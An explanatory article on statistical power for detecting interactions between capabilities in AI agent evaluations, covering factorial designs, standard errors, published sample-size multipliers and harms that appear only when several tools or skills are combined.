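# Statistical power for detecting interactions between AI capabilities in evaluations

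## Interaction effects and power in an AI evaluation

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. For example, two medicines that are each safe alone can be harmful together, and a trial that gave each medicine to a separate group would not detect this. The same thing can happen in an AI evaluation, which measures how often a model succeeds at a set of tasks. Developers often run language models as agents, using software that lets the model act over many steps and gives it some combination of tools, memory and written instructions. Even if an evaluator has tested each of these additions alone and found no problem, two of them together may let the agent do something that neither allowed by itself. Whether the evaluation would detect this depends on which configurations the evaluator ran and how many trials they ran of each.

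### Four cells

Suppose the task is something the developer would rather the agent could not do, such as breaking into a practice computer network. Tool A is a network scanner. Skill B is a file of instructions that the agent can load while it works. The evaluator runs the agent with and without A, and with and without B.

A and B are the factors, which the experiment deliberately varies, and each has two levels, on and off. Each combination of levels is a cell, so this experiment has four cells. An experiment that runs every combination has a factorial design. Medical researchers use nearly the same vocabulary. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) calls a cell a "treatment group" but otherwise defines the terms as here. Everything else about the agent stays fixed. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents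 on particle-physics work, treats cost limits and the computing environment as conditions to record, which become part of the experimental design only when someone varies them on purpose.

Here are two invented sets of true success rates and every effect one can compute from them. Differences between percentages are in percentage points (pp).

| | Additive case | Combination-only case |
|---|---|---|
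| Neither | 10% | 0% |
| A only | 20% | 0% |
| B only | 20% | 0% |
| Both | 30% | 40% |
| Simple effect of A, B off | 20 − 10 = 10 pp | 0 − 0 = 0 pp |
| Simple effect of A, B on | 30 − 20 = 10 pp | 40 − 0 = 40 pp |
| Main effect of A | (10 + 10) / 2 = 10 pp | (0 + 40) / 2 = 20 pp |
| Simple effect of B, A off | 20 − 10 = 10 pp | 0 − 0 = 0 pp |
| Simple effect of B, A on | 30 − 20 = 10 pp | 40 − 0 = 40 pp |
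| Main effect of B | (10 + 10) / 2 = 10 pp | (0 + 40) / 2 = 20 pp |
| Interaction effect | 10 − 10 = 0 pp | 40 − 0 = 40 pp |

A simple effect is the effect of one factor while the other stays at a stated level. A main effect averages the simple effects over the other factor's levels. The interaction effect is the amount by which one factor's effect changes when the other factor changes, a difference of two differences:

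interaction = (both − B only) − (A only − neither)

The interaction is easier to interpret when rearranged as both − (A only + B only − neither). The part in brackets is the rate someone would predict for the combination by adding the separate effects of A and B to the baseline. In the additive case, that prediction is 20 + 20 − 10 = 30%, which is the true rate. In the combination-only case, the prediction is 0%, but the true rate is 40%.

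The main effects in the right-hand column can mislead. Tool A adds nothing without B and 40 points with it, so its main effect of 20 points matches its effect in neither case. The best purely additive model of those four cells gives fitted rates of −10%, 10%, 10% and 30%. The first is impossible, and the last understates the danger by a quarter, since the actual rate with both tools is 40%. Kahan and colleagues call the comparison of everyone who got A with everyone who did not an analysis "at the margins", and they note that it assumes the factors do not interact.

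Published tables can mislead here too, because the coefficient reported for a factor depends on how the analyst coded it. Gelman (2018) compares the options in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. If off and on are coded as 0 and 1, the coefficient of A in a model that includes the interaction is the simple effect of A with B off. If they are coded as −0.5 and 0.5, it is the main effect of A. Coding them as −1 and 1 shrinks the coefficients, and the 40-point interaction above would have a coefficient of 10.

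*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks in four conditions, with and without a set of skills and with and without a "meta prompt" of general working rules. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on one agent framework, task success was 8% with neither, 55% with skills, 62% with the meta prompt and 58% with both. The paper's table lists +47 points as the main effect of skills, but this is 55 − 8, the simple effect with the meta prompt off. With the meta prompt on, skills change success by −4 points, so the main effect as defined here, the average of the two simple effects, is about 21.5 points. The interaction is −4 − 47 = −51 points, because either aid alone raises success by about 50 points and adding the second changes it by less than 5.

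### Standard error, power and the 2.8 rule

The rates in the table are true long-run rates, and an evaluator never sees those. What the evaluator has is a count from a limited number of trials, and another run of the same experiment would give a slightly different count. The standard error measures that scatter: it is the standard deviation that an estimate would show over many repetitions of the whole experiment. For a success rate *p* from *n* independent trials, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 100 trials per cell, a rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 points and a rate of 20% has one of 4 points. For the difference between two independent estimates, the squares add: √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. (The formula returns zero for a cell with no successes at all, which plainly overstates what anyone knows about that cell. Cells near 0% need other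 methods.)

In the additive case, the true simple effect of tool A is 10 points, and the evaluator estimates it with a standard error of 5. Whether that is precise enough depends on two error rates. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, explains both. A false positive is reporting an effect where none exists, and the significance level is the probability of that error that the researcher accepts, by convention 5%. A false negative is failing to report an effect that exists. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a stated size, and researchers by convention aim for 80%.

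These two conventions together fix how large a true effect must be, counted in standard errors. The clearest account of the steps comes from MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, written for evaluators of social programmes:

1. Suppose that the true effect is zero. Over many repetitions the estimates form a bell curve around zero, and 5% of them land more than 1.96 standard errors away, on one side or the other. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore reports an effect only when the estimate lies beyond 1.96.
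2. Now suppose that the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors. The bell curve sits with its centre on the cut-off, half of the estimates fall short, and power is 50%.
3. To reach 80%, the curve must move further out, until only a fifth of it remains below the cut-off. On a normal curve, a fifth of the area lies more than 0.84 standard errors below the centre.
4. The centre must therefore sit at 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero.

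A design's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect it detects with the stated power. Under these conventions, it is about 2.8 times the standard error. MDRC puts the multiplier at 2.83 and Gelman at 2.8, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

With 100 trials per cell, the smallest effect the evaluator can detect with 80% power is about 14 points, or closer to 15 because the standard error grows slightly as the second rate rises. The true effect of 10 points is two standard errors from zero, so the evaluator has about a 52% chance of detecting it. Reaching 80% power requires a standard error of 10/2.8, or about 3.6 points, which means 196 trials in each of the two cells.

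Miller puts the same arithmetic in a form that suits benchmarks, where a model may answer each question several times. The number of questions needed to tell two models apart is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here the subscripts A and B denote the two models being compared, and δ is the difference to detect. The term ω² is the variance, across questions, of the gap between the models' underlying success rates. Each σ² is the variance of one model's answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers each model gives per question. With plausible values, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions. If the benchmark is fixed at 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the extra answers in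 this example make the measurement more accurate but not the model.

People misread the minimum detectable effect in two ways. One is to assume that no smaller estimate can be significant. MDRC shows that the cut-off for significance is 1.96 standard errors, not 2.8, so an estimate about 70% as large as the minimum detectable effect is already significant. The more worrying mistake, at least where safety is concerned, is to treat a non-significant result as a finding of no effect. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how stored memories drift when different language models handle them, avoids this mistake. One of its treatments changed the drift score by 0.009, which was not significant. Multiplying the standard error by 2.8 gave a minimum detectable effect of about 0.033, three to four times the observed change. The paper concludes that its data cannot separate "no effect"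 from "too small to detect", and that a sample ten to fifteen times as large would be needed. That sample size is less certain than the other figures because it treats a very noisy estimate of the effect as the true size.

### The cell that nobody ran

A common way to test an agent's parts is to start from a baseline and switch on one at a time. For tool A and skill B, this yields three cells (neither, A only and B only). Calculating the interaction also requires the rate with both on, and extra trials in the other three cells can't replace it. An evaluator who knows that all three rates are exactly 0% can't tell from those data whether the missing rate is 0% or 40% without assuming that the effects add up, which is what the test is supposed to determine.

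In *Do Interactions Matter?* (1989), the statistician George Box jokes about an experimenter studying how to get rabbits. An empty hutch produces none, and neither does a doe or a buck alone. The experimenter is ready to give up until a colleague suggests putting the doe and buck together, which produces eight. In Box's industrial example, engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF varied three features of a bearing in all eight combinations and found that two of the changes, made together, lengthened its life fivefold. Firms had made such bearings for decades without finding this, and Box thinks this was likely because engineers had been changing one thing at a time.

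He also responds to a claim some engineers had recently been hearing, that interactions are unimportant or can be removed by measuring the outcome on another scale. Changing the scale sometimes removes an interaction and sometimes creates one. In the additive case above, each factor alone doubles the success rate, so someone who thinks in ratios would predict 40% for the combination and see the 30% as a shortfall. When the rates are 0%, 0%, 0% and 40%, no rescaling that keeps different rates different can remove the interaction, because the first three values remain equal and the fourth still differs from them.

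Many studies begin with the full system and remove one part at a time, so they never run the cell with both parts off. These studies do observe the combination, but in the combination-only case, removing either A or B lowers the score by 40 points, and a reader might credit each with the whole effect. For five of their eleven pairings of model and agent framework, Li and colleagues ran only the two extremes, everything off and everything on, because frontier models are expensive to test. The extremes show how much the two aids add together but not how much each contributes, so Li and colleagues estimate separate contributions only for five other pairings, which have all four cells.

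A complete design doubles in size with each on/off factor added. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with three of its tools switched on and off in every combination. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells, and five on/off factors would give 32.

### Three questions about a combination

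Someone worried about tool A and skill B might want to know whether the pair is dangerous, whether it is more dangerous than one would predict from A and B separately, or which of the many possible pairs is the dangerous one. These questions are easy to confuse, and answering them requires different amounts of data.

To judge whether a given pair of capabilities is dangerous, an evaluator needs the rate in the cell with both on, not the interaction. The evaluator can compare that rate with a limit fixed in advance or with the rate when both are off, and neither comparison requires the other two cells. If the limit were 25%, the additive case would breach it at 30% with an interaction of exactly zero, although neither A nor B breached it alone. An interaction can also be very large when the combination adds almost nothing, as with the 51-point interaction for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

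The interaction effect measures how far the danger exceeds what the parts predict, and estimating it takes all four cells. If effects reliably add up, an evaluator can save work by testing parts separately and predicting the combinations. Sometimes that seems to work. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) crossed five components of an agent in 32 cells, using a small model on a question-answering benchmark. Adding up the five separate effects explained 87% of the variation in cells held out of the fit, while a model with ten extra terms for pairwise interactions explained only 75%. That is decent evidence for additivity in that system, though 32 averages are few for a model with 16 parameters, and the outcome was the quality of answers, not harm. Detecting an interaction usually takes more data than detecting the effect of one factor. How much more depends on the interaction's shape, as *How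 Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains for psychology experiments. Kahan and colleagues say that one trial generally cannot do both well, and they report that many medical trials set up to look for an interaction lack the power to test for one.

The evaluator has to search for dangerous combinations, with no particular pair in mind beforehand. Ten on/off attachments form 45 pairs and 1,024 complete configurations. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive when the pair doesn't interact, so testing 45 harmless pairs that don't interact would produce about two false positives on average. A stricter cut-off for each test reduces false positives but also makes real interactions harder to detect, because it raises the 1.96 included in the 2.8.

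## Why interactions usually need more data than main effects

An interaction is usually harder to detect than a main effect because its estimate is noisier and the interaction is often smaller. The extra noise follows from algebra and is the same in every experiment with equal cells. The size of the interaction depends on the factors and cannot be derived this way. Published estimates of how much more data an interaction needs range from no more to over twenty times as much. Most of that variation comes from different assumptions about the interaction's size or different choices of what to compare it with.

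### The two standard errors

Suppose an evaluator runs N trials, split equally among the four cells formed by tool A and skill B, and single results have the same standard deviation σ within each cell. The average of *n* independent trials then has a squared standard error of σ²/*n*. As before, when independent averages are added or subtracted, their squared standard errors add.

The main effect of A compares the N/2 trials with A on to the N/2 trials with A off, so its standard error is

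√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four cell averages, each from only N/4 trials:

√(σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction is the difference between A's two simple effects, and A's main effect is their sum divided by two. The sum and difference of independent estimates have the same standard error, so dividing the sum by two gives the main effect half the standard error of the interaction.

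For a success rate, σ is largest when the rate is 50%, where it equals 50 points. At that maximum, with 400 total trials, the standard error is 5 points for the main effect and 10 for the interaction. By the 2.8 rule, the smallest effect that the evaluator can detect with 80% power is 14 points for the main effect and 28 for the interaction.

Assuming a constant σ is harmless in the middle of the scale. σ is 50 points at a success rate of 50% and 46 points at 30% or 70%, and Gelman's original post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, treats binary outcomes of this kind as a case where the approximation works. The approximation fails near 0% or 100%. A cell with a 1% success rate has a σ of about 10 points, so it is much less noisy than a cell with a 50% rate.

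### Sixteen, four and one

The required sample size depends on the size of the interaction as well as its standard error. Gelman assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. In the example from his 2023 follow-up, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, a treatment has an effect of 15 in one group and 25 in another, so the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. The interaction is half as large as the main effect and has twice the standard error, so its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. (The follow-up states this ratio backwards in one step, but its conclusion is right.) Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up the factor of 4 takes 4² = 16 times as many observations.

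The same reasoning works for any pair of effects. If d₀ is A's effect with B off and d₁ its effect with B on, then

multiplier = (2 × main effect / interaction)² = ((d₀ + d₁) / (d₁ − d₀))²

Gelman works out two other cases, one with effects of 10 and 30 points and one with effects of 0 and 40. All three cases have a main effect of 20 points, which takes 196 trials to detect with 80% power if σ is 50 points. The last two columns of the table apply to an evaluator who runs only those 196 trials and then tests the interaction.

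| A's effect, B off and on | Interaction | Multiplier | Trials for 80% power on the interaction | Power with 196 trials | Average overstatement when significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 25 | 10 | 16 | 3,136 | 10% | 3.5 times |
| 10 and 30 | 20 | 4 | 784 | 29% | 1.8 times |
| 0 and 40 | 40 | 1 | 196 | 80% | 1.1 times |

The multiplier can also fall below 1. If A lowers the outcome by 10 points without B and raises it by 50 with B, the main effect is still 20 points but the interaction is 60. Detecting the interaction then takes fewer than half as many trials as detecting the main effect.

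Gelman chose one half with psychology and medicine in mind, where a treatment typically works for everyone but somewhat better for some people. He calls 16 the result of "one particular set of assumptions". If the effects were 0 and 40, he doubts he would care about the main effect at all, and he would report the two effects separately. Tool A has effects like these in a conjunctive pattern, where the outcome changes only when both factors are present.

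### What happens in an experiment sized for the main effect

Evaluators who run an experiment with 10% power to detect an interaction usually do so unknowingly, because they choose a sample size that suits the main effect and test the interaction afterwards.

With the same 400 trials, a true main effect of 14 points gives 80% power. On Gelman's assumption, the interaction is then 7 points. Its standard error is 10 points, so it is 0.7 standard errors from zero. The estimate reaches the cut-off of 1.96 only if chance raises it by another 1.26 standard errors, which happens in about one experiment in ten.

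The other nine experiments miss a real interaction, and the one that detects it greatly overstates its size. An estimate must reach 19.6 points to be significant, which is 2.8 times the true 7, so every significant estimate overstates the size of the interaction by at least that factor. Gelman simulated a million such estimates and found that the significant ones averaged 2.4 standard errors, against a true value of 0.7. In the example, that is about 24 points instead of 7. Roughly 4% of the significant results have the wrong sign.

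An evaluator who finds a surprising interaction in a small experiment should therefore expect the estimate to shrink in a larger one. If the small experiment shows two capabilities together adding 24 points of danger, they may really interact, but the estimate could still be wrong by a factor of three.

Gelman mainly worries about researchers who turn to interactions when the main effect disappoints them. One of his examples is a claim that the size of men's arms affects their political attitudes, which depended on letting the effect vary with their parents' social status. He wants researchers to stop hunting for significant interactions in data that can barely reveal a main effect, and to accept that their estimates will be uncertain. He doesn't conclude that they should ignore interactions or assume that they are zero. His figure of 16 applies only to a conventional test, not to Bayesian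 or regularised methods, which pull noisy estimates towards what was plausible beforehand.

One of his readers objected to framing the problem in terms of significance, and suggested saying instead that the confidence interval for an interaction is twice as wide as the one for the main effect. That seems a sensible way to report an evaluation, since it doesn't require guessing the size of the interaction. With 400 trials, the evaluator would know the main effect to within about 10 points and the interaction to within about 20.

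### Significant here, not significant there

If power for interactions is this low, the large number of published interactions is puzzling. One explanation Simonsohn discusses on the research-methods blog Data Colada is that many researchers never test the interaction. They find that A's effect is significant with B on but not with B off, and conclude that the effect depends on B.

One effect can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them is not significant. In an example from the blog post *the difference* (2005), two estimates are 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The larger is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is clearly significant, and the smaller is only 1. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14, so it is barely more than one standard error from zero. The data are quite compatible with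 two identical effects. Gelman and Stern (2006) make the same point in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*.

This also applies to results further from the 5% line. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives the example of a *p*-value of 0.005, which most researchers would consider strong evidence, and one of 0.2, which most would dismiss. The corresponding estimates are 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero. If they come from two experiments of the same size, the difference between them is 1.53 with a standard error of √2, which puts it about 1.1 of its own standard errors from zero.

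Testing tool A's effect separately with and without skill B, then reporting an interaction if only one test is significant, often produces false positives. Suppose A has exactly the same effect in both conditions and each test has 50% power. In half of all such experiments, only one test will be significant, and the evaluator will wrongly report an interaction. Even with 80% power in each test, this happens 32% of the time. A direct test of the difference between the two effects would make that mistake 5% of the time.

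Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, counted how often researchers compare the significance levels of two effects instead of testing the interaction. They read 513 articles from five leading journals and found 157 that compared two effects in a way that invited this error. Of these, 78 tested the interaction and 79 compared significance levels at least once. Among a further 120 articles in cellular and molecular neuroscience, at least 25 contained the error and none used the right test. In about a third of the erroneous cases in the main sample, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the missing test would have been significant anyway, and in the rest they could not tell.

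In one of their invented examples, researchers use light to silence a brain region in ten genetically modified mice and ten controls. The effect on a brain signal is significant in the modified mice (*p* = 0.012) but not in the controls (*p* = 0.3), yet the interaction in the simulated data isn't significant. An agent evaluation can have the same structure, with a network scanner in place of the light and agents with or without a skill file in place of the two groups of mice. Someone who compared the separate tests might conclude that the scanner is only dangerous with the skill file, and release it on its own. The separate tests don't support this decision, because the scanner's effect without the skill file may be just as large.

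Nieuwenhuis and colleagues point out that when the same subjects appear in both conditions, the error bars on each condition's average do not show how precisely the researchers have estimated the change between conditions. Evaluators have the same problem when they run the same tasks with a tool on and off, as they often do. They need a chart that shows the change itself, with its own standard error.

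### Why the published multipliers differ

On Data Colada, Simonsohn gives a rule that looks quite different from Gelman's. He considers a common sequence in psychology, in which Study 1 has two cells and finds an effect, and Study 2 adds a second factor to show that the effect goes away. Under his rule, Study 2 needs at least twice as many participants per cell as Study 1.

In his example, a well-known experiment, people rated cartoons as funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which makes the face smile, than while holding it between their lips. The follow-up tested whether the effect shrank if people held the pen only after seeing the cartoons. The original experiment had 31 people per cell, so the follow-up needed at least 62 per cell, but it had only 21. The interaction wasn't significant, and the researchers took this as evidence for their theory.

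The doubling comes from the standard errors above. If the second factor removes the effect completely, the interaction is as large as the original simple effect. But the interaction is a difference between two simple effects, so its standard error is √2 times as large at the same cell size. This reduces power from 80% to 51%, and restoring 80% power takes twice as many people per cell. The new study also has twice as many cells, so the total rises fourfold, from 100 people to 400. If the second factor removes only 70% of the effect, the total is 800.

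For complete removal, the multiplier is 1 in the last row of Gelman's table but 4 in Simonsohn's analysis, because they compare the interaction with different effects. Simonsohn compares it with the effect in a two-cell study. When σ is 50 points, detecting a 40-point effect in that study takes 49 trials, while detecting a 40-point interaction takes 196 trials across four cells, four times as many. Gelman compares the interaction with the main effect in the same four cells. That main effect is only 20 points, because it averages 40 with 0, so detecting it also takes 196 trials.

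Simonsohn's comparison is useful for an evaluator who has tested tool A in a two-cell experiment and wants to know how many more trials a test with B will need. Gelman's is useful for an evaluator who has already run all four cells to test the main effects.

Wahlsten's multiplier of 7 to 9 applies to factors whose effects multiply. Suppose A and B each double the success rate, so that it is 10% with neither, 20% with either one alone and 40% with both. A adds 10 points without B and 20 with it, so the formula gives (30/10)² = 9. The multiplier is smaller for stronger factors and larger for weaker ones. It is about 7 if each factor multiplies the rate by 2.2, and 25 if each multiplies it by 1.5.

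Sommet and colleagues, in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, sort interactions by shape. Their recommendations, as Schweizer and Köppel (2025), in *In Search of the Lost Interaction*, summarise them, are for 80% power and a typical effect in psychology:

- 256 participants if the second factor reverses the effect
- 1,024 if it removes the effect
- 5,575 if it only weakens the effect

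Under the standard error formula, these numbers fit a simple effect of 0.35 standard deviations that becomes −0.35, 0 or 0.20 when the second factor changes, so the interactions are 0.70, 0.35 and 0.15. A two-cell study of the original 0.35 effect would also need 256 people. The fourfold increase from 256 to 1,024 is Simonsohn's rule, and the weakened effect needs a much larger sample because the interaction is only 0.15.

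| Source | Compared with | What B does to A's effect | Multiplier for the total sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelman | Main effect, same four cells | Raises it from 15 to 25 | 16 |
| Wahlsten | Main effect, same four cells | Roughly doubles it | 7 to 9 |
| Data Colada | Simple effect, two cells | Removes it | 4 |
| Data Colada | Simple effect, two cells | Removes 70% of it | 8 |
| Sommet and colleagues | Simple effect, two cells | Reverses it | 1 |
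| Sommet and colleagues | Simple effect, two cells | Weakens it from 0.35 to 0.20 | 22 |

A table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, a paper on medical trials, has the same progression. With a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the total sample needed quadruples each time the interaction halves, from 664 for an interaction of 0.6 to 2,656 for 0.3 and 10,624 for 0.15.

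An interaction takes less data to detect when the effect reverses, because the two simple effects lie on opposite sides of zero and the difference between them is larger than either. Schweizer and Köppel cite an example by Lakens in which two studies have the same sample size and the same largest simple effect, but the study in which the effect reverses has nearly three times the power of the other. They fault Gelman and his co-authors for discussing only interactions in which the effect doesn't reverse. This is a fair criticism of the general claim that interactions are hard to find, but not of the arithmetic.

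### Do factorial designs give equal power for both?

Some statisticians and textbooks maintain that a balanced factorial experiment detects interactions as easily as main effects. Henson argues this in *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge. He notes that estimating a main effect means adding two of the four cell averages and subtracting the other two. Estimating the interaction means doing the same with a different pairing, so the estimates are equally noisy. He simulated experiments with 40 people and found about 35% power for both main effects and for the interaction.

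Whether the noise looks equal depends on how the analyst codes the factors. Gelman ran three simulations with 1,000 observations and a σ of 10, changing only the numbers that stand for off and on:

| Codes for off and on | Standard error, coefficient of A | Standard error, coefficient of the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

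The −0.5 and 0.5 coding gives the main effect, whose standard error is half that of the interaction. The 0 and 1 coding gives the simple effect with B off, which uses only half the data, so its standard error is √2 times that of the main effect. Under the −1 and 1 coding, the main-effect and interaction coefficients have equal standard errors, and this is the scale on which Henson's argument works.

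But that coding also divides the main effect by two and the interaction by four. With effects of 15 and 25, the main effect of 20 becomes a coefficient of 10, and the interaction of 10 becomes 2.5. The two coefficients have the same standard error, but the interaction coefficient is a quarter as large, so the multiplier is still 4² = 16. Changing the units of the interaction doesn't change how much data the test needs, because the estimate and its standard error change by the same factor.

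Results under the 0 and 1 coding can also be confusing because they depend on which level counts as "off", as another of Gelman's readers explained with a medical trial. In the combination-only case from the previous section, with rates of 0%, 0%, 0% and 40%, the coefficient is 0 for skill B and 40 for the interaction. If the developer always ships the agent with tool A, and the analyst therefore codes "A on" as 0, the same data give coefficients of 40 for B and −40 for the interaction. The interaction has only changed sign, but skill B now looks dangerous instead of harmless.

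Henson's simulation gave all three coefficients the same value on the −1 and 1 scale. Converted back, this means an interaction twice as large as either main effect, which is the last row of Gelman's table. Gelman gets a multiplier of 1 there, so the two agree on the mathematics. Jones (2025), in *Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects?*, simulated such a case with nine observations per cell and true averages of 0.5 in three cells and 2.5 in the cell with both treatments. Power was 83% for each main effect and 82% for the interaction. So the textbook claim of equal power holds when neither treatment has an effect alone but the two together have a large one, which Jones calls a "corner case" that rarely occurs in practice.

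An experiment has equal power for A's main effect and for the interaction whenever A works at only one level of B, a slightly wider condition than Jones allows. Psychologists predict this whenever they expect a second factor to make an effect disappear. The condition also covers negative interactions in which either treatment alone produces the full effect and adding the other changes nothing. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the previous section come close to this case, since either aid alone did about as well as both together.

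Henson acknowledges that interactions may be smaller in reality, but sets this possibility aside because he wants to know what follows when nobody has information about their size. Jones thinks people do have such information. They disagree about how large interactions tend to be, which only experiments can settle.

### How large interactions turn out to be

Engineers who plan factorial experiments commonly expect main effects to be larger than two-factor interactions, a rule of thumb called effect hierarchy. Li's MIT dissertation, *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, pooled 113 data sets from published factorial experiments to measure regularities among main effects and interactions. Such regularities help planners decide which combinations to leave out. However, they describe typical factors, and a few pairs can still have interactions much larger than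 their main effects, as in the bearing design in Box's story.

In psychology the evidence is less direct. Sommet and colleagues examined 159 studies from influential journals and estimated that their median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%. That is very low, but Sommet and colleagues had to assume the typical sizes, and Schweizer and Köppel mention that these may be too small.

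Evidence from replications doesn't depend on that assumption. Schweizer and Köppel report an analysis by Altmejd and colleagues of 131 attempts to repeat published findings in psychology and economics. Of the 41 studies whose central result was an interaction, 8 (20%) replicated, compared with 48 of the other 90 (53%). Small true effects in underpowered studies would produce this gap, but so would searching through subgroups until something turned up significant, in which case many of the interactions never existed. The replication rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

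Schweizer and Köppel think that low power and implausible hypotheses both contributed, and they combine the two in the positive predictive value, the probability that a significant result is true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 interactions, of which 200 are real. With 10% power they detect 20 of these, and a 5% significance level produces 40 false positives among the other 800, so only a third of the significant results are true. If power rises to 80%, they detect 160 real interactions with the same 40 false positives, and four in five significant results are true.

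They also explain that researchers may have tested so many implausible interactions partly out of a habit of establishing a main effect and then checking whether it varies by age or gender, with no particular reason to think it would. Interactions tested this way are likely to be small if they exist at all, and they fill the literature from which people estimate typical sizes. An evaluator might instead suspect that tool A and skill B interact because the skill file explains how to exploit what the scanner finds. That mechanism suggests a shape for the interaction, and planning on Gelman's one half would make poor use of that knowledge.

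A strong mechanism can look weak if the factors don't always take effect. MRC CBU shows by simulation that errors in measuring two factors reduce power for their interaction more than for their main effects, because the interaction depends on the product of the two. An evaluator knows exactly which tools an agent had, but the agent may not use them. Suppose the agent opens the skill file in half of the trials and runs the scanner in half, independently. The simple effect of either one alone is half what it would be with constant use, so detecting it takes 4 times as many trials. The interaction falls to a quarter, because the agent uses both in only a quarter of the trials, so detecting it takes 16 times as many.

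An evaluator can gain some power without running more trials. Henson finds that measuring the same people in all four cells raises power from about 35% to about 60%, equally for main effects and interactions. Sommet and colleagues report a 75% gain in power from repeating measurements across the levels of one factor, and a 21% gain from committing in advance to the direction of the interaction. If the effect is expected to disappear completely at one level, testing for that specific pattern gains 62%.

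## Harm that appears only when capabilities are combined

Gelman's factor of 16 doesn't apply to a harm that appears only when two capabilities are combined, because the interaction is then twice as large as either main effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* includes such a case, with effects of 0 and 40. Suppose the agent breaks into the practice network in 20% of trials when it has both tool A and skill B, and never otherwise. If Δ is this 20-point rise, each main effect is Δ/2 and the interaction is Δ.

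The standard errors are 2σ/√N for the main effects and 4σ/√N for the interaction, so all three effects lie Δ√N/(4σ) standard errors from zero and take the same number of trials to detect. Setting the ratio to 2.8 and solving for N gives

N = 2.8² × 16σ²/Δ² = 7.84 × 16σ²/Δ²

Detecting a Δ of 20 points takes 784 trials in total across the four cells when σ is at its maximum of 50 points. The 16 in this formula comes from the interaction's standard error, not from Gelman's multiplier, which is 1 here.

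### Harms that need three or more parts

Suppose the harm appears only when all *k* on/off factors are on. A complete factorial design splits N trials evenly across 2^k cells, so each cell average has a squared standard error of 2^k σ²/N.

The *k*-way interaction extends the difference of two differences. With three factors, it is the amount by which the interaction between A and B changes when C changes. Written out, it adds half of the cell averages and subtracts the other half, so the squared standard errors of all 2^k cells add up to 4^k σ²/N. The standard error is 2^k σ/√N. All cells but one have the same rate, so the interaction is again Δ, and the required sample is

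N = 7.84 × 4^k σ²/Δ²

Each additional factor quadruples it. For a Δ of 20 points, three factors take 3,136 trials and five take 50,176.

Testing simpler effects doesn't make the harm easier to detect. With five factors, switching on A changes the rate by 20 points in only one of the 16 settings of the other four, so its main effect is 20/16 = 1.25 points. The standard error of that estimate is a sixteenth of the five-way interaction's, but the effect is also a sixteenth as large. The ratio of effect to standard error is the same for every pairwise, three-way and four-way interaction, so the harm is equally hard to detect in all 31 effects.

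The design needs many trials because so few of them include the dangerous combination. Only 1,568 of the 50,176 trials have all five parts on, and the interaction estimate also includes the noise from the other 31 cells at full weight. An evaluator who suspects in advance that only the full combination is dangerous can use the same design but compare that one cell with the average of all the others, which takes about 1,619 trials.

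### Testing the full system directly

Skipping the other combinations reduces the number of trials further. The evaluator compares the rate of harm when every capability is on with the rate in a control where every capability is off. Detecting a 20-percentage-point difference takes 98 trials of each, or 196 in total, regardless of how many capabilities the system has.

A significant difference shows that the full system is more dangerous than the control, but not which parts are responsible. The result would be the same if the network scanner caused the whole increase in danger and removing any of the other four parts changed nothing. The evaluator also doesn't learn how the agent would behave with only A and B, or with a different three of the five parts. This may not matter if the developer ships one fixed system and only wants to know whether to release it, but it matters a great deal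 if customers can choose which parts to install.

To find out which parts the harm needs, the evaluator can add a cell for each part with only that part removed. With five parts, this makes six cells, including the one with every part on, and takes 588 trials at 98 per cell. In a conjunctive pattern, every removal lowers the rate by 20 points, and each comparison has 80% power, though the chance that all five are significant is lower. Even if every removal lowers the rate, there may be no task that needs all five parts, because different parts may help with different tasks.

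*General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) gives a condition for telling these cases apart. If the success rate with all *k* parts on is higher than the sum of the *k* rates with one part missing, some tasks must succeed with everything on and fail when any single part is missing. For example, suppose the agent completes 5% of tasks with only A, 5% with only B and 21.7% with both. The tasks it completes with just one part make up at most 10% of the total, so it completes at least 11.7% with both parts but not with either one alone.

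Testing the condition requires *k* + 1 cells instead of 2^k. If the trials are split equally, the standard error of the excess is (*k* + 1)σ/√N, so the required sample grows with the square of *k* + 1. The table gives the total trials needed for 80% power when the harm rate is 20% with all capabilities on and zero otherwise, assuming σ is 50 percentage points.

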